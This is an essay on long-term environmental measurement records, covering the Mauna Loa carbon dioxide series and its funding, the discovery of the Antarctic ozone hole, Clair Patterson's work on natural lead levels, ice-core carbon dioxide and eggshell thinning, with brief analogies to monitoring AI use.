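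Keeling and colleagues filled the gap, and the incomplete month of May, with estimates from a curve fitted to the rest of the data. These estimates are adequate for drawing a graph, but they contain no information about what happened in those months. The gap mattered because growth seemed to slow in the early 1960s. Keeling and colleagues could not rule out that the slowdown was partly an effect of the instrument, and there was no other continuous record in the northern hemisphere to check it against. Flasks from the South Pole showed a similar change, which suggests that at least some of the slowdown was real. NOAA's growth figure for 1964, 0.31 ppm, is still the lowest in a table that runs to 2024. NOAA gives it the same uncertainty as every other year, but that uncertainty comes from comparing two sets of instruments that ran side by side only from 1974.

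Nobody can recover the missing readings, because the air that passed the observatory in those months has since mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Air trapped in polar ice preserves past levels, but each sample blends several years or more. A gap can also break the calibration. Stored reference gases can maintain the scale through a short interruption, but if the old instrument is gone before anyone compares it with the new one, a difference between them looks like a change in the air. Long records of AI use will have a similar problem whenever a company changes how it classifies conversations without running the old and new methods together for a time.

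### Funders and "routine" monitoring

In *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, Sundquist and Keeling (2009) used Charles Keeling's files to reconstruct the programme's funding from 1956 to 2005. (The second author is Ralph Keeling, who took over the programme.) No agency ever took lasting responsibility for funding it. The steadiest support came from a series of National Science Foundation grants, each lasting two or three years. Other agencies, United Nations bodies and the electricity industry contributed at various times. According to the American Institute of Physics, the annual sum at stake was barely $200,000.

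Officials at the National Science Foundation told Keeling that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely, and once asked him to separate it from his basic research so that another agency could take it over. One funder required two discoveries a year. In 1981 the Department of Energy announced that it would stop paying for carbon dioxide monitoring, but backed down after a congressional hearing drew press attention. As late as 2013, Ralph Keeling had to appeal to the public for money to pay salaries.

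The funders' position was partly reasonable. In 1965 a Weather Bureau manager asked what would happen to the supply of reference gases if Keeling lost interest, and a record that depends on one man's grant applications is at risk. But neither the bureau's parent agency nor the National Bureau of Standards could yet run its own carbon dioxide programme. Sundquist and Keeling also deny that anyone can cleanly separate research from routine measurement, and the history of the calibration supports them. Scientists discovered that oxygen affected the analyser because they compared several kinds of analyser and tried to explain why the readings disagreed. A technician following a fixed procedure would have had no reason to suspect the error.

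NOAA started measuring at Mauna Loa in May 1974, and its programme has run in parallel with the Scripps programme since. Comparing their measurements can reveal faults in either. When the Scripps programme was short of money in the 2010s, a NOAA official said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* that his agency could not simply absorb Keeling's stations, because the value of having two networks lay in their independence.

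Political sympathy does not explain all the difficulty. The physicist Will Happer supports long-term measurements of carbon dioxide even though he thinks more of it is beneficial. The purpose of a long record is to keep making the same measurements, but Happer complained in an interview that Revkin reprinted in *A Vital Challenge* that Congress asks scientists whether they weren't doing the same thing 20 or 50 years ago.

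### Could other measurements replace Mauna Loa?

Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022 and cut off the road to the observatory. Measurements there stopped on 29 November, and NOAA used a site on Maunakea, a volcano about 21 miles to the north, until readings resumed at Mauna Loa in July 2023. Builders finished a temporary access road in March 2026, but NOAA could not yet say when mains power would return.

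A second threat was a proposed budget cut. In April 2025 SpaceDaily reported that the Trump administration planned to cut NOAA's budget by $1.6 billion and eliminate its research branch. The proposed budget would have closed Mauna Loa and three other US sites that track greenhouse gases, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump’s Budget Would End 7 Decades of Mauna Loa Greenhouse Gas Measurements*. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) reported in August that Congress, which decides the budget, had so far left NOAA's funding largely intact. The observatory was still supplying data in June 2026.

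Supporters of closure could rightly argue that Mauna Loa is no longer needed to show that carbon dioxide is rising. NOAA collects air at stations around the world, and annual growth at Mauna Loa typically differs from the global figure by about 0.26 ppm, a tenth of the recent annual rise. The months of measurements on Maunakea also showed that a nearby site can stand in during an emergency.

Smaller changes would be harder to follow. If countries cut emissions, atmospheric carbon dioxide would at first rise only slightly more slowly, and natural variation could easily hide the difference. Detecting it would take readings accurate to about a tenth of a part per million on a stable calibration scale. A replacement station would have its own seasonal swing and local contamination, so scientists would need several years of overlap with Mauna Loa to establish how the two differ. The proposed cuts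 made such an overlap less likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) warned that the Scripps and NOAA programmes were at risk at the same time, which would remove the protection of having two.

Satellites cover far more of the planet than ground stations, but they estimate carbon dioxide from sunlight that has passed through the whole atmosphere, and haze or thin cloud can bias the result. *Trump Cuts to Keeling Curve?* (2025), an opinion piece in the Del Mar Sandpiper, notes that satellite records are also shorter and less precise. Researchers correct satellite biases by comparing the data with ground and aircraft measurements, so closing ground stations would make the satellite data less reliable too.

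## Ground stations against satellites: the ozone hole

Scientists expected CFCs to thin the ozone layer so slowly that instruments would barely detect the change. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that models in the early 1980s predicted a global loss of about 1% per decade. Researchers expected to see it first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone. The actual loss was far larger and occurred over Antarctica in spring. By October 1983 both a British ground station and an American satellite had recorded it, but nobody published it as a long-term decline until May 1985.

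### How a Dobson spectrophotometer measures ozone

The ground station used a spectrophotometer designed by the Oxford physicist Gordon Dobson, which had been the standard instrument for measuring ozone since the 1930s. Ozone absorbs some ultraviolet wavelengths much more strongly than slightly longer ones, so the more ozone is overhead, the weaker the shorter wavelengths are relative to the longer ones. The instrument spreads sunlight with prisms and picks out one wavelength of each kind. The observer turns a dial that dims the stronger beam until the two match, and the dial reading gives their original ratio.

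If scattering by air and haze is left aside, the calculation is:

ln(R₀ ÷ R) = (a₁ − a₂) × μ × X

Here R is the ratio of the light's intensity at the shorter wavelength to its intensity at the longer one, measured at the ground, and R₀ is the same ratio above the atmosphere. The terms a₁ and a₂ describe how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength, X is the amount of ozone overhead, and μ corrects for slanting sunlight. At noon in mid-October, sunlight reaching the British station at Halley passes through about 2.5 times as much ozone as it would if the sun were overhead, according to the British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data*.

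The result is in Dobson units. One unit is enough ozone to form a pure layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure, so 300 units would form a layer 3 millimetres thick. For illustration, suppose every 100 units in the light's path halve the ratio. With the sun overhead, 300 units would reduce it to an eighth of its value in space, and 200 units to a quarter.

Using a ratio protects the measurement from many faults. A dirty lens dims both wavelengths by about the same proportion, so it hardly changes the ratio. Haze dims them by slightly different proportions, but observers can remove most of that error by measuring a second pair of wavelengths and subtracting one result from the other.

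Observers still need a value for R₀, which they cannot measure directly from the ground. They estimate it by taking readings as the sun rises or sinks, while μ changes and the ozone stays roughly constant. They then plot the logarithm of the ratio against μ and extend the straight line back to μ = 0 to find the ratio they would measure with no atmosphere. The British calibrated their Antarctic instruments this way because sending one away for comparison could have interrupted the record for two years, and the journey might have altered the instrument.

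### The decline at Halley

Halley stands on a floating ice shelf at 76° south, and its ozone record began in September 1956. Dobson had expected the first spring readings to resemble those from the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, but they were about 150 units lower. He suspected a mistake until the same thing happened the following year. The cause was the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that isolates Antarctic air each winter and lasts well into spring.

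Dobson had discovered a natural difference between the hemispheres, but some people cite this episode as evidence that the ozone hole existed before CFCs could have caused it. The British Antarctic Survey gives a normal October value of about 300 units for 1956–75, compared with 149 in 1996. Those early readings became the baseline that later revealed the loss.

Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and worked through a backlog of readings on paper forms. He told Norton (1999), in the oral-history interview *Jon Shanklin*, that before a public open day he had compared recent ozone values with those from about ten years earlier. He hoped to reassure visitors that spray cans were harmless, but the recent October values were noticeably lower.

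His superior, Joe Farman, was unconvinced, because October ozone depended on when the vortex broke up, which varied from year to year. An earlier analysis had identified autumn, around February and March, as the best season for detecting a trend because daily variation was smallest then. Farman's own *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) had found only small long-term trends. Choosing the least variable season makes sense if the expected change is similar all year, but this loss was concentrated in spring, when ozone naturally varied much more.

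As Shanklin processed more of the record, he kept finding low values each October. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Two-thirds of the earlier October value would be about 200 units. Shanklin's analysis of November 1984 persuaded Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner to prepare a paper. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) announced the decline the following May.

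### Ruling out a faulty instrument

The survey had already planned to replace Halley's old spectrophotometer, number 31, with number 123. The two instruments ran side by side for about two weeks in the southern summer of 1981–82, and their readings agreed. A simple mismatch between them therefore did not cause the later low readings.

Two weeks of testing in summer could not rule out a fault that appeared only in spring, but the team also tested the instrument every month with standard lamps. If cold or dirt had affected it seasonally, the lamp readings would have changed, and they did not. Failing to align the instrument with the sun changed the result by only a few units, and the decline continued even though new observers took over every two years.

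The seasonal pattern was the strongest evidence that the decline was real. The same instrument showed a large fall in October and no clear change in March, and it was hard to think of an error that would affect only the October readings. Shanklin thought the calibration might be accurate only to about 10%, but ozone had fallen by roughly a third.

Establishing the cause was harder. Farman and colleagues reported that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, and proposed that very low temperatures made Antarctic ozone unusually sensitive to chlorine. Their graph plotted falling ozone alongside rising CFCs, with the CFC scale inverted. Shanklin later told Norton that they had adjusted the axes to make the curves match and perhaps should not have. Two quantities that change steadily over the same years often appear related, so the match was weak evidence that chlorine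 was the cause.

### What happened to the satellite data

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried an instrument that mapped ozone across the globe. According to a common story, NASA's computers discarded the low Antarctic values, and its scientists found them only after reading the British paper. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits to repeating this story before checking it.

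The software marked the low values as doubtful but did not delete them. The satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back into space, which depends partly on the ozone's height. So the software calculated total ozone by comparing each reading with 21 standard profiles of how ozone is typically distributed with height, covering totals from 200 to 650 units. It flagged values far outside that range because it could not calculate them reliably. Gavin gives the lower cut-off as 180 units, which would allow some extrapolation below the lowest profile.

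The data were also late. Both ultraviolet instruments on the satellite had deteriorated within a year of launch, and an expert panel judged them unsuitable for detecting the small changes that models predicted. NASA found a correction for total ozone in about 1983, but processing ran about nine months behind because of slow computers and poor data links. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data, say the team processed the October 1983 readings in June 1984 and noticed the anomaly within hours. Gavin says processing began in August.

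The team first suspected the satellite, then looked for a ground station to check it against. The shared international archive contained readings from a Dobson instrument at the South Pole of about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's value. These readings were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument, but they looked normal and the station had a good reputation. The station's operators later withdrew them.

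Data from Halley could have resolved the disagreement, but they were not in the archive. Shanklin had written to NASA's Wallops Island centre on 10 October 1983, reporting low values of about 200 units. He asked whether satellite data could confirm them and whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico might be responsible. The centre replied in November that it had forwarded his letter to a colleague. The satellite team worked at another centre, and there is no record that the question reached it. Nobody there could have answered yet, because the relevant data were still unprocessed.

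Correct South Pole readings for October 1984 matched the satellite data. In December the NASA team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, where they showed a map of the low-ozone region. The abstract predates the British paper by five months, which is good evidence against the common story. The false South Pole readings delayed confirmation by about four months, from June to October 1984. Processing had already taken eight months, and another eight passed between the abstract and the conference.

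Farman remained critical. In a British Library interview quoted in a reader comment on Gavin's article, he recalled that NASA's system had flagged about 70% of the October data without anyone being told how much it was setting aside. His account conflicts with Bhartia and McPeters's on how quickly the team noticed. In both accounts, though, the system was poor at getting unexpected results to people who could interpret them.

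### What each record could show

The decline had started well before the October 1983 readings caused alarm. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues in a 1988 international assessment, gives satellite values for each October in the band from 70° to 80° south, which includes Halley. The means below are calculated from those yearly values.

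| Years | October mean (Dobson units) | Lowest October value |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1970–72 | 326 | 237 |
| 1979 | 333 | 235 |
| 1980–82 | 273 | 186 |
| 1983–84 | 243 | 162 |

A check for values outside fixed limits cannot reveal a decline until the readings cross those limits. Someone had to compare October readings from different years, as Shanklin did at Halley. If monitoring of AI systems reports only unusual single events, it could miss a slow loss of human control for the same reason.

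The continuous satellite record was also short. It began only in late 1978, although an earlier satellite had supplied useful Antarctic values for 1970–72. Shanklin recalled that some satellite researchers blamed the falling ozone on the sun's activity, which rises and falls over about eleven years. They could not distinguish a natural swing from a lasting decline because they had data for only half a cycle, while Halley's record covered more than two.

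A single station could not establish how far the loss extended. The vortex might have moved so that Halley lay nearer its ozone-poor centre, without any change in the total amount of ozone. Such movement is a problem for fixed stations. Hassler, Bodeker and colleagues (2011), in *Changes in the polar vortex*, found that the vortex had shifted eastward over the years and that the records of four Antarctic stations had diverged in the two decades before their study. Halley also has no useful sunlight in winter. *Recent measurements of total ozone at British Antarctic Survey stations* reported that ozone is already disappearing quickly by the time the sun is high enough for frequent readings.

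Maps from the satellite showed that the low values covered an area at least as large as Antarctica. They also helped test whether the ozone had moved elsewhere. A ring of ozone-rich air surrounds the continent, and it should have gained ozone if the missing gas had moved there. But from 1979 to 1987 the ring's maximum also fell, by about 75 to 100 units.

Satellites still depended on ground stations for calibration. Hartmann and colleagues report that the satellite's readings had drifted by about 0.4% a year relative to the worldwide network of Dobson instruments. That drift would have hidden the predicted ozone loss of 1% per decade. It mattered much less in Antarctica, where average October ozone at 80° south fell from 319 Dobson units in 1979 to 157 in 1987.

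The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported unusually low ozone at Syowa, another Antarctic station, in 1984. His measurements, taken between February 1982 and January 1983, received little attention. They could not have established a long-term decline on their own, but they would have helped the NASA team, which had only two conflicting records, from the satellite and the South Pole, and no way of telling which was wrong. Several other measurements existed, but different institutions held them, and the people who needed them did not know about them.

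### Tying the loss to chlorine

By 1987 the decline was beyond doubt, but scientists still disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine and bromine from manufactured chemicals. Others thought that air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring, bringing ozone-poor air from below. A third group suggested that solar activity had created nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. Measurements of total ozone could not distinguish these explanations because all three predicted a decline.

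The chlorine explanation needed new chemistry. The cycle that Molina and Rowland had described requires free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful near 40 kilometres but scarce in the Antarctic lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone was disappearing. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986), proposed that reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone. These clouds form when the air falls below about −78 °C. When sunlight returns in spring, chlorine monoxide (ClO) can then sustain a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms:

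ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2Cl + O₂

2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

If this explanation was right, air inside the vortex should contain a great deal of chlorine monoxide. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a high-altitude research aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the vortex to measure it. At about 18 kilometres, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the aircraft entered the vortex, reaching about one part per billion, far above the level outside.

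On a flight in late August, chlorine monoxide was already high but ozone had not yet fallen much. By mid-September ozone had dropped sharply in the same region, and the two measurements nearly mirrored each other, with ozone falling where chlorine monoxide rose, even over short distances.

The mirror-image pattern of chlorine monoxide and ozone could have been misleading on its own, because many gases change at the edge of the vortex. The case for chlorine was stronger because chlorine monoxide was present before the ozone disappeared. Other measurements from the campaign counted against the rival explanations. Rising air would have carried plenty of nitrous oxide up from below, but the vortex contained little of it. The vortex also contained too little of the nitrogen oxides that the solar explanation required.

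Gavin describes the campaign's evidence for chlorine as definitive. Laboratory work was also essential, because it showed how quickly the proposed reactions could destroy ozone. Jones and Shanklin (1995) write in *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* that theory, observations and laboratory results together led to the conclusion that chlorine from CFCs was the main cause.

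### Detecting the recovery

As countries stopped producing CFCs, chlorine in the stratosphere began to decline slowly, and scientists now had to detect a gradual increase in ozone, rather than a decrease, despite large yearly variations. Weather in the stratosphere largely determines the size and depth of each ozone hole, the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. Halley's lowest spring value in 2019 was the highest since 1982, according to the British Antarctic Survey. But the following season the polar vortex lasted until early January, and ozone reached record lows for the time of year. Neither season was good evidence about the long-term trend.

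In 2025 Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues reported a more demanding statistical test in *Nature*. They used climate models to calculate the pattern, or fingerprint, that falling levels of ozone-destroying chemicals should leave in Antarctic ozone at each height and in each month, and compared it with satellite observations from 2005 onwards. They also used simulations to estimate how often natural variation alone would produce a similar pattern. The fingerprint became clearer as the record lengthened, and with data up to 2018 they could attribute the recovery mainly to the decline in those chemicals with 95% confidence.

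Looking for a pattern across heights and months makes better use of the data than looking for a rise in a single October average. A mild winter might increase ozone for a season, but it is unlikely to reproduce the whole pattern for years. The confidence level still depends on the models simulating natural variation realistically, since a model with too little variation would make a chance trend look significant.

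Detecting the start of a recovery is also easier than predicting when it will finish. By extending different curves through its ozone data, the British Antarctic Survey estimated that the last ozone hole would occur in about 2035 with one curve and about 2070 with another.

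## Reconstructing levels from before the pollution: lead, carbon dioxide and eggshells

The British team had a baseline for ozone because the record at Halley began about two decades before the ozone hole appeared, but nobody had a baseline for lead. People have smelted lead ores on a large scale since about 2500 BC, and by the time chemists could measure traces of lead in air, food and blood, industry had spread the metal everywhere. Most specialists took the typical levels that chemists found to be natural.

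Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), exposed the mistake in the 1960s. It had lasted because the people researchers chose as unexposed had absorbed industrial lead, and lead had also contaminated the laboratories' chemicals and air.

### Contaminated comparison groups

Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead, and his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the companies behind leaded petrol. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes Kehoe's search for unexposed people. He first tested workers at a factory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the petrol additive tetraethyl lead, choosing men who didn't handle it. When critics objected that these men might also have absorbed lead, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers too and concluded that it was a normal part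 of the human body, but they cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery.

Patterson objected to the word "normal" because it could mean common or natural. He called the lead levels in modern people "typical" and used "natural" only for levels from before people began to spread lead. A study of how AI affects human judgement could make Kehoe's mistake if its "unaided" comparison group had already worked with AI assistants for years.

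### The clean laboratory

Patterson discovered the contamination while trying to calculate the Earth's age from the lead in meteorites. He began this work at the University of Chicago in 1948, and his samples picked up lead whenever they were exposed to air, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Clair C. Patterson*.

Patterson ran blanks to find out how much lead his own procedure added. A blank goes through every step of the analysis without a sample, so any lead in the result must have come from the laboratory, and the analyst subtracts that amount from the real measurements. Tilton (1998), in *Clair Cameron Patterson*, recalls that the early Chicago blanks contained about 100 nanograms of lead, which was very impressive at the time. But a kilogram of ancient polar ice contains only about 1 nanogram.

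Subtraction fails when the contamination is much larger than the amount of lead in the sample. Suppose blanks vary between 80 and 120 nanograms of lead, and the sample contains 1 nanogram. The readings will fall between 81 and 121, and subtracting an average blank of 100 will give anything from −19 to 21. Subtracting a blank also doesn't remove lead that entered the sample before it reached the laboratory, for instance from a saw or a collecting bottle.

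Patterson therefore had to remove the contamination instead of correcting for it. At Caltech he filtered the air, purified the water, and redistilled commercial chemicals because he didn't trust their purity. His staff wore gowns and masks. He measured the remaining lead by isotope dilution, adding a known amount of lead with an unusual mixture of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights). He could then use a mass spectrometer to find the ratio of added lead to original lead, and calculate the original amount from it. Losing part of the sample after the two have mixed doesn't affect the result, because the ratio stays the same. But the method can't distinguish the sample's original lead from contamination, so it still depends on a clean laboratory.

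### The estimate of 1965

In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, published in September 1965, Patterson argued that the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Most specialists then believed that industry had no more than doubled the lead in people's surroundings.

Patterson estimated in his essay *Lead Pollution* that rivers carried 11,000 tons of dissolved lead a year into the northern oceans in prehistoric times. He estimated that about 430,000 tons a year reached the oceans when he was writing, some 40 times the natural flow. World lead production had reached 3.5 million tons a year by 1966, over 300 times the natural flow, but that ratio exaggerates the pollution because much of the lead in batteries or pipes stays there for years. Petrol was an obvious possible source of the pollution because its makers used 310,000 tons of lead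 a year in it, and motorists burned it in the open air.

Patterson could not measure the natural amount of lead in a human body, because he had no unpolluted people to test, so he inferred it from other metals. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Plants take up calcium but exclude much of the heavier metals, and the animals that eat them exclude still more. He used barium, which is also heavy but had little industrial use, to estimate how much lead they would exclude. He calculated that calcium would be 12,000 times as abundant as lead in unpolluted plants and 500,000 times as abundant in unpolluted mammals. An adult contains about a kilogram of calcium, so he estimated the natural amount of lead at 2 milligrams, compared with about 200 milligrams in the average American.

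He also compared how much lead people absorbed each day. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, gives these figures for a city dweller who doesn't smoke:

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical (micrograms a day) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |

Air supplied only a small part of the lead that entered the body, but the lungs absorb about 40% of the lead they take in, compared with about 5% for the gut. Smoking a pack and a half a day added 10 micrograms of lead, because growers sprayed tobacco with lead arsenate.

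The typical values came from direct measurements, but every natural value was an estimate. The estimates were not fully consistent, since they imply a thirtyfold increase in absorption but a hundredfold increase in body burden. The hundredfold figure depended heavily on the barium analogy. If bodies excluded lead only a tenth as well as Patterson assumed, the natural burden would have been 20 milligrams and the ratio 10. He obtained the natural value for blood by assuming that blood lead rises in proportion to body burden, so it was not independent evidence.

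### The reply from Kehoe and his allies

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see Patterson's faults for themselves. He objected that his own Mexican data suggested a natural burden of 40 to 60 milligrams of lead, which would make the American average only about four times the natural level. He thought long use had sealed the villagers' pottery, and that most of the extra lead in their food came from soil, which people in any primitive society would also swallow. He also asked how Patterson could calculate natural amounts of germanium and thallium when nobody had detected either in ordinary human bodies.

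Kehoe also argued that typical levels were safe. He had never seen lead poisoning in anyone with less than 0.8 parts per million in the blood, and the average American had about 0.25. In his experiments, healthy adults excreted as much lead as they took in. Another toxicologist had just returned from a World Health Organization conference where, Tilton reports, fifteen nations agreed that the environment was adding no more lead to people's bodies than it had twenty years earlier.

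The point about soil was reasonable, and Kehoe was right that Patterson had extrapolated a long way. But levels that had not changed since the 1940s could still have been far above natural levels the whole time. The excretion experiments had a similar weakness, since a person can excrete as much lead as they take in even when the level in their body is high. Patterson also pointed out that Kehoe had not measured the lead his subjects inhaled. The threshold of 0.8 applied only to recognisable poisoning, and could not rule out harm too slight to produce symptoms.

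To settle the natural level of lead, researchers needed samples from before the pollution and a laboratory clean enough to measure them, rather than more argument about barium.

### Lead in Greenland snow

Smelters lose roughly 1% of their lead up the chimney as fine particles, which rain and snow wash out of the air. Murozumi, Chow and Patterson reasoned in *The Possibility of Measuring Variations in the Intensity of Worldwide Lead Smelting* that differences in the weather average out over a year, so yearly layers of polar snow should show how much lead was in the air.

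In 1965 Patterson's team cut blocks of snow from the walls of tunnels and trenches in northern Greenland. They wore plastic suits, used acid-cleaned steel tools, and collected recent snow far upwind of the nearest camp. They dated the layers by seasonal changes in the snow's texture, the decay of radioactive lead-210, and fallout from nuclear tests. They used carbon-14 to date the oldest ice, which was from about 800 BC.

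Murozumi, Chow and Patterson published the results in 1969. The oldest ice contained less than 1 nanogram of lead per kilogram. Snow from about 1750 contained 20, and the level rose to 50 by 1860, 80 by 1940 and 210 by 1965. Calcium and sea salt hardly changed over the last two centuries of the record, so dustier or stormier air did not explain the rise. Individual measurements were scattered, partly because the team had mixed summer and winter snow unevenly, not yet realising that lead varies with the season.

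These measurements showed that a baseline from 1750 would have been far too high. Lead was by then already more than 20 times its level in the oldest ice, because people had been smelting it for over four thousand years, often to extract silver. Someone who compared 1965 only with 1750 would have found a tenfold increase, when the increase since the oldest ice was roughly 200-fold.

Other laboratories disputed the result. Two groups reported 45 and 70 nanograms of lead per kilogram in Greenland ice from before 1900, with no upward trend. In *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice* (1981), Ng and Patterson tested similar drilled cores by chiselling off successive layers from the outside in. The outside of the Greenland cores contained about a million nanograms per kilogram and the centre about 1.4. Drilling had coated the ice with lead, some of which had reached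 the centre, so even the lowest reading was only an upper limit on the ice's original lead content. The cleaner measurements supported a roughly 300-fold increase over 3,000 years. Volcanoes and sea spray could not account for 99% of the excess lead in the air, and the increase in the snow followed the growth of industrial emissions.

Snow exaggerates the change in the air, though. Ng and Patterson noted that the excess of industrial lead was about ten times greater in snow than in the air above it, so a 300-fold rise in snow may mean a rise closer to 30-fold in the air. Patterson's laboratory also had contamination problems. It first reported that lead in Antarctic snow had risen about tenfold, but according to Tilton, later work with better blanks reduced this to a factor of two. Ultraclean measurements from central Greenland, published in 1995, confirmed the Greenland rise and found that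 lead had fallen since the 1960s and 1970s.

### Bones and tuna

Lead in snow shows how much was in the air, but Patterson's claim was about human bodies. In 1979 Ericson, Patterson and others compared modern bones with skeletons of Peruvians who had lived about 1,600 years earlier. Tilton reports that the modern bones contained 700 to 1,200 times as much lead, while barium had not changed. A general difference in diet would probably have changed barium too. Settle and Patterson's *Lead in Albacore* (1980) put the increase in lead at 500 times.

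Archaeologists can date a skeleton by carbon-14 or by the objects buried with it. The main difficulty in estimating the person's lead exposure is that bone keeps changing after burial. In *Lead in ancient human bones and its relevance to historical developments*, Patterson, Shirahata and Ericson found that lead from soil moisture replaces some of the calcium in buried bone, which makes ancient people look more polluted than they were. Barium enters bone in the same way, but industry has not altered the ratio of barium to calcium in living people. A higher ratio in an old bone than in living people is therefore a sign that the bone has absorbed metal from the soil.

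Tooth enamel is denser than bone and resists this better. *Natural skeletal levels of lead in Homo sapiens sapiens uncontaminated by technological lead* examined ten people who lived on the Pacific coast of North America a thousand years ago. Relative to calcium, their ribs contained four times as much lead as their enamel, and about thirty times as much barium. At the lead-to-calcium ratios in these enamel and rib samples, a body containing a kilogram of calcium would have held between 0.1 and 0.5 milligrams of lead. Patterson's estimate of 2 milligrams was therefore probably too high, and his ratio of 100 too low.

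Evidence from other laboratories supported this conclusion. *Bone analysis* found a median of 0.21 micrograms of lead per gram in the bones of mummies from Qilakitsoq in Greenland, close to the lowest values from ancient Peru and Sudan. It used only routine precautions against contamination, so the true level may have been slightly lower. *Lead in Archeological Human Bones Reflecting Historical Changes in Lead Production* (Erel, Pinhasi and colleagues, 2021) measured bones from about 12,000 years of Italian history and found that lead exposure followed lead production.

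The tuna study directly tested ordinary laboratories' measurements. US fisheries laboratories had reported 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, so canned tuna seemed to contain less than twice as much lead as fresh. Settle and Patterson found 0.3 in fresh tuna and 1,400 in tuna from cans sealed with lead solder, nearly 4,700 times as much.

Contamination hides a difference like this because it adds lead to both samples. If a laboratory adds 400 nanograms per gram to each, true values of 0.3 and 1,400 become about 400 and 1,800, and the ratio between them falls from about 4,700 to 4.5. The fisheries laboratories must have made other errors too, since their figure for canned fish was lower than Caltech's and contamination can only raise a reading.

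When Caltech staff prepared a piece of fresh tuna and the fisheries laboratory analysed it, the laboratory measured 20 nanograms of lead per gram. Clean preparation had removed most of the error, which suggests that much of the lead came from cutting and handling the fish. The remaining gap between 20 and 0.3 probably arose during the analysis. The Christian Science Monitor's *High lead levels in food cans may be a hazard* reported at the time that regulators had relied on such measurements to judge lead-soldered cans safe.

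### Identifying a source by its isotopes

The mixture of isotopes in a sample of lead can show where the lead came from, which the amount alone cannot. Lead has four stable isotopes. Uranium and thorium slowly decay into three of them, lead-206, lead-207 and lead-208, while the amount of lead-204 stays fixed. When an ore forms, its lead separates from most of the uranium and thorium, and the proportions nearly stop changing. Ores of different ages and histories therefore have different proportions, and smelting and burning do not noticeably change them.

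If a sample contains lead from two known sources, a simple formula gives the share from each:

share from petrol = (R − Rₙ) ÷ (Rₚ − Rₙ)

R is the ratio of lead-206 to lead-207 in the sample, Rₙ the ratio in natural lead and Rₚ the ratio in petrol. If natural lead had a ratio of 1.20 and petrol 1.15, a sample with a ratio of 1.16 would have got about 80% of its lead from petrol. The calculation fails if there is a third source or if the natural and petrol ratios are nearly equal.

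In the winter of 1962–63, Patterson and his colleague Tatsumoto collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California. The lead in the snow had the same isotope ratios as lead in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south, and in petrol from San Diego, as Caltech recounted fifty years after the 1965 paper. The ratios did not match those of lead in prehistoric sediments off the Californian coast. This was good evidence that the lead in the snow was industrial and probably came from petrol. It did not establish that the lead had travelled from Los Angeles, because petrol burned nearer the mountain may have had the same ratios.

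### Carbon dioxide in ice bubbles

Polar ice also preserves air. The weight of later snowfalls compresses snow into ice, usually at a depth of 50 to 100 metres, and seals the air in its pores into bubbles. Researchers crush the ice in a vacuum and measure the carbon dioxide that escapes. Antarctic cores show that the level was about 280 parts per million before industry, and had stayed within about ten parts per million of that for most of the previous thousand years. Keeling's first full year of measurements at Mauna Loa averaged 316 parts per million, already 13% above the natural level.

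Dating the gas is harder than dating the ice. Scientists can date the ice by counting yearly layers or matching volcanic ash and acid to known eruptions. But air moves through the pores until they close, so it is younger than the ice around it. The difference is about 30 years at Law Dome, an Antarctic site with heavy snowfall, and thousands of years in the dry interior. Diffusion also blends air from different years, and the bubbles close at different times, so a bubble sample can show a lasting rise but would smooth away a brief one.

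Chemical reactions can also add carbon dioxide. Greenland ice contains dust with carbonates, which release the gas when they react with acids in the ice, so Antarctic ice is more reliable. The best check is to compare air trapped in ice with direct measurements from the same years. The youngest bubbles at Law Dome contain air from the 1970s, and their carbon dioxide levels match the direct measurements.

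### Eggshells in museum collections

In the 1950s the British naturalist Derek Ratcliffe noticed that peregrine falcons were breaking their own eggs. Egg collecting had been a popular hobby for a century, so he could compare recent shells with older ones. Collectors had blown out the contents through a small hole, so it was difficult to measure a shell's thickness without damaging it. As a proxy, Ratcliffe divided the weight of the empty shell in milligrams by its length times its breadth in millimetres. A shell that weighs 3,900 milligrams and measures 52 by 41 millimetres has a value of 1.83. A shell of the same size that weighs a fifth less must be thinner or less dense.

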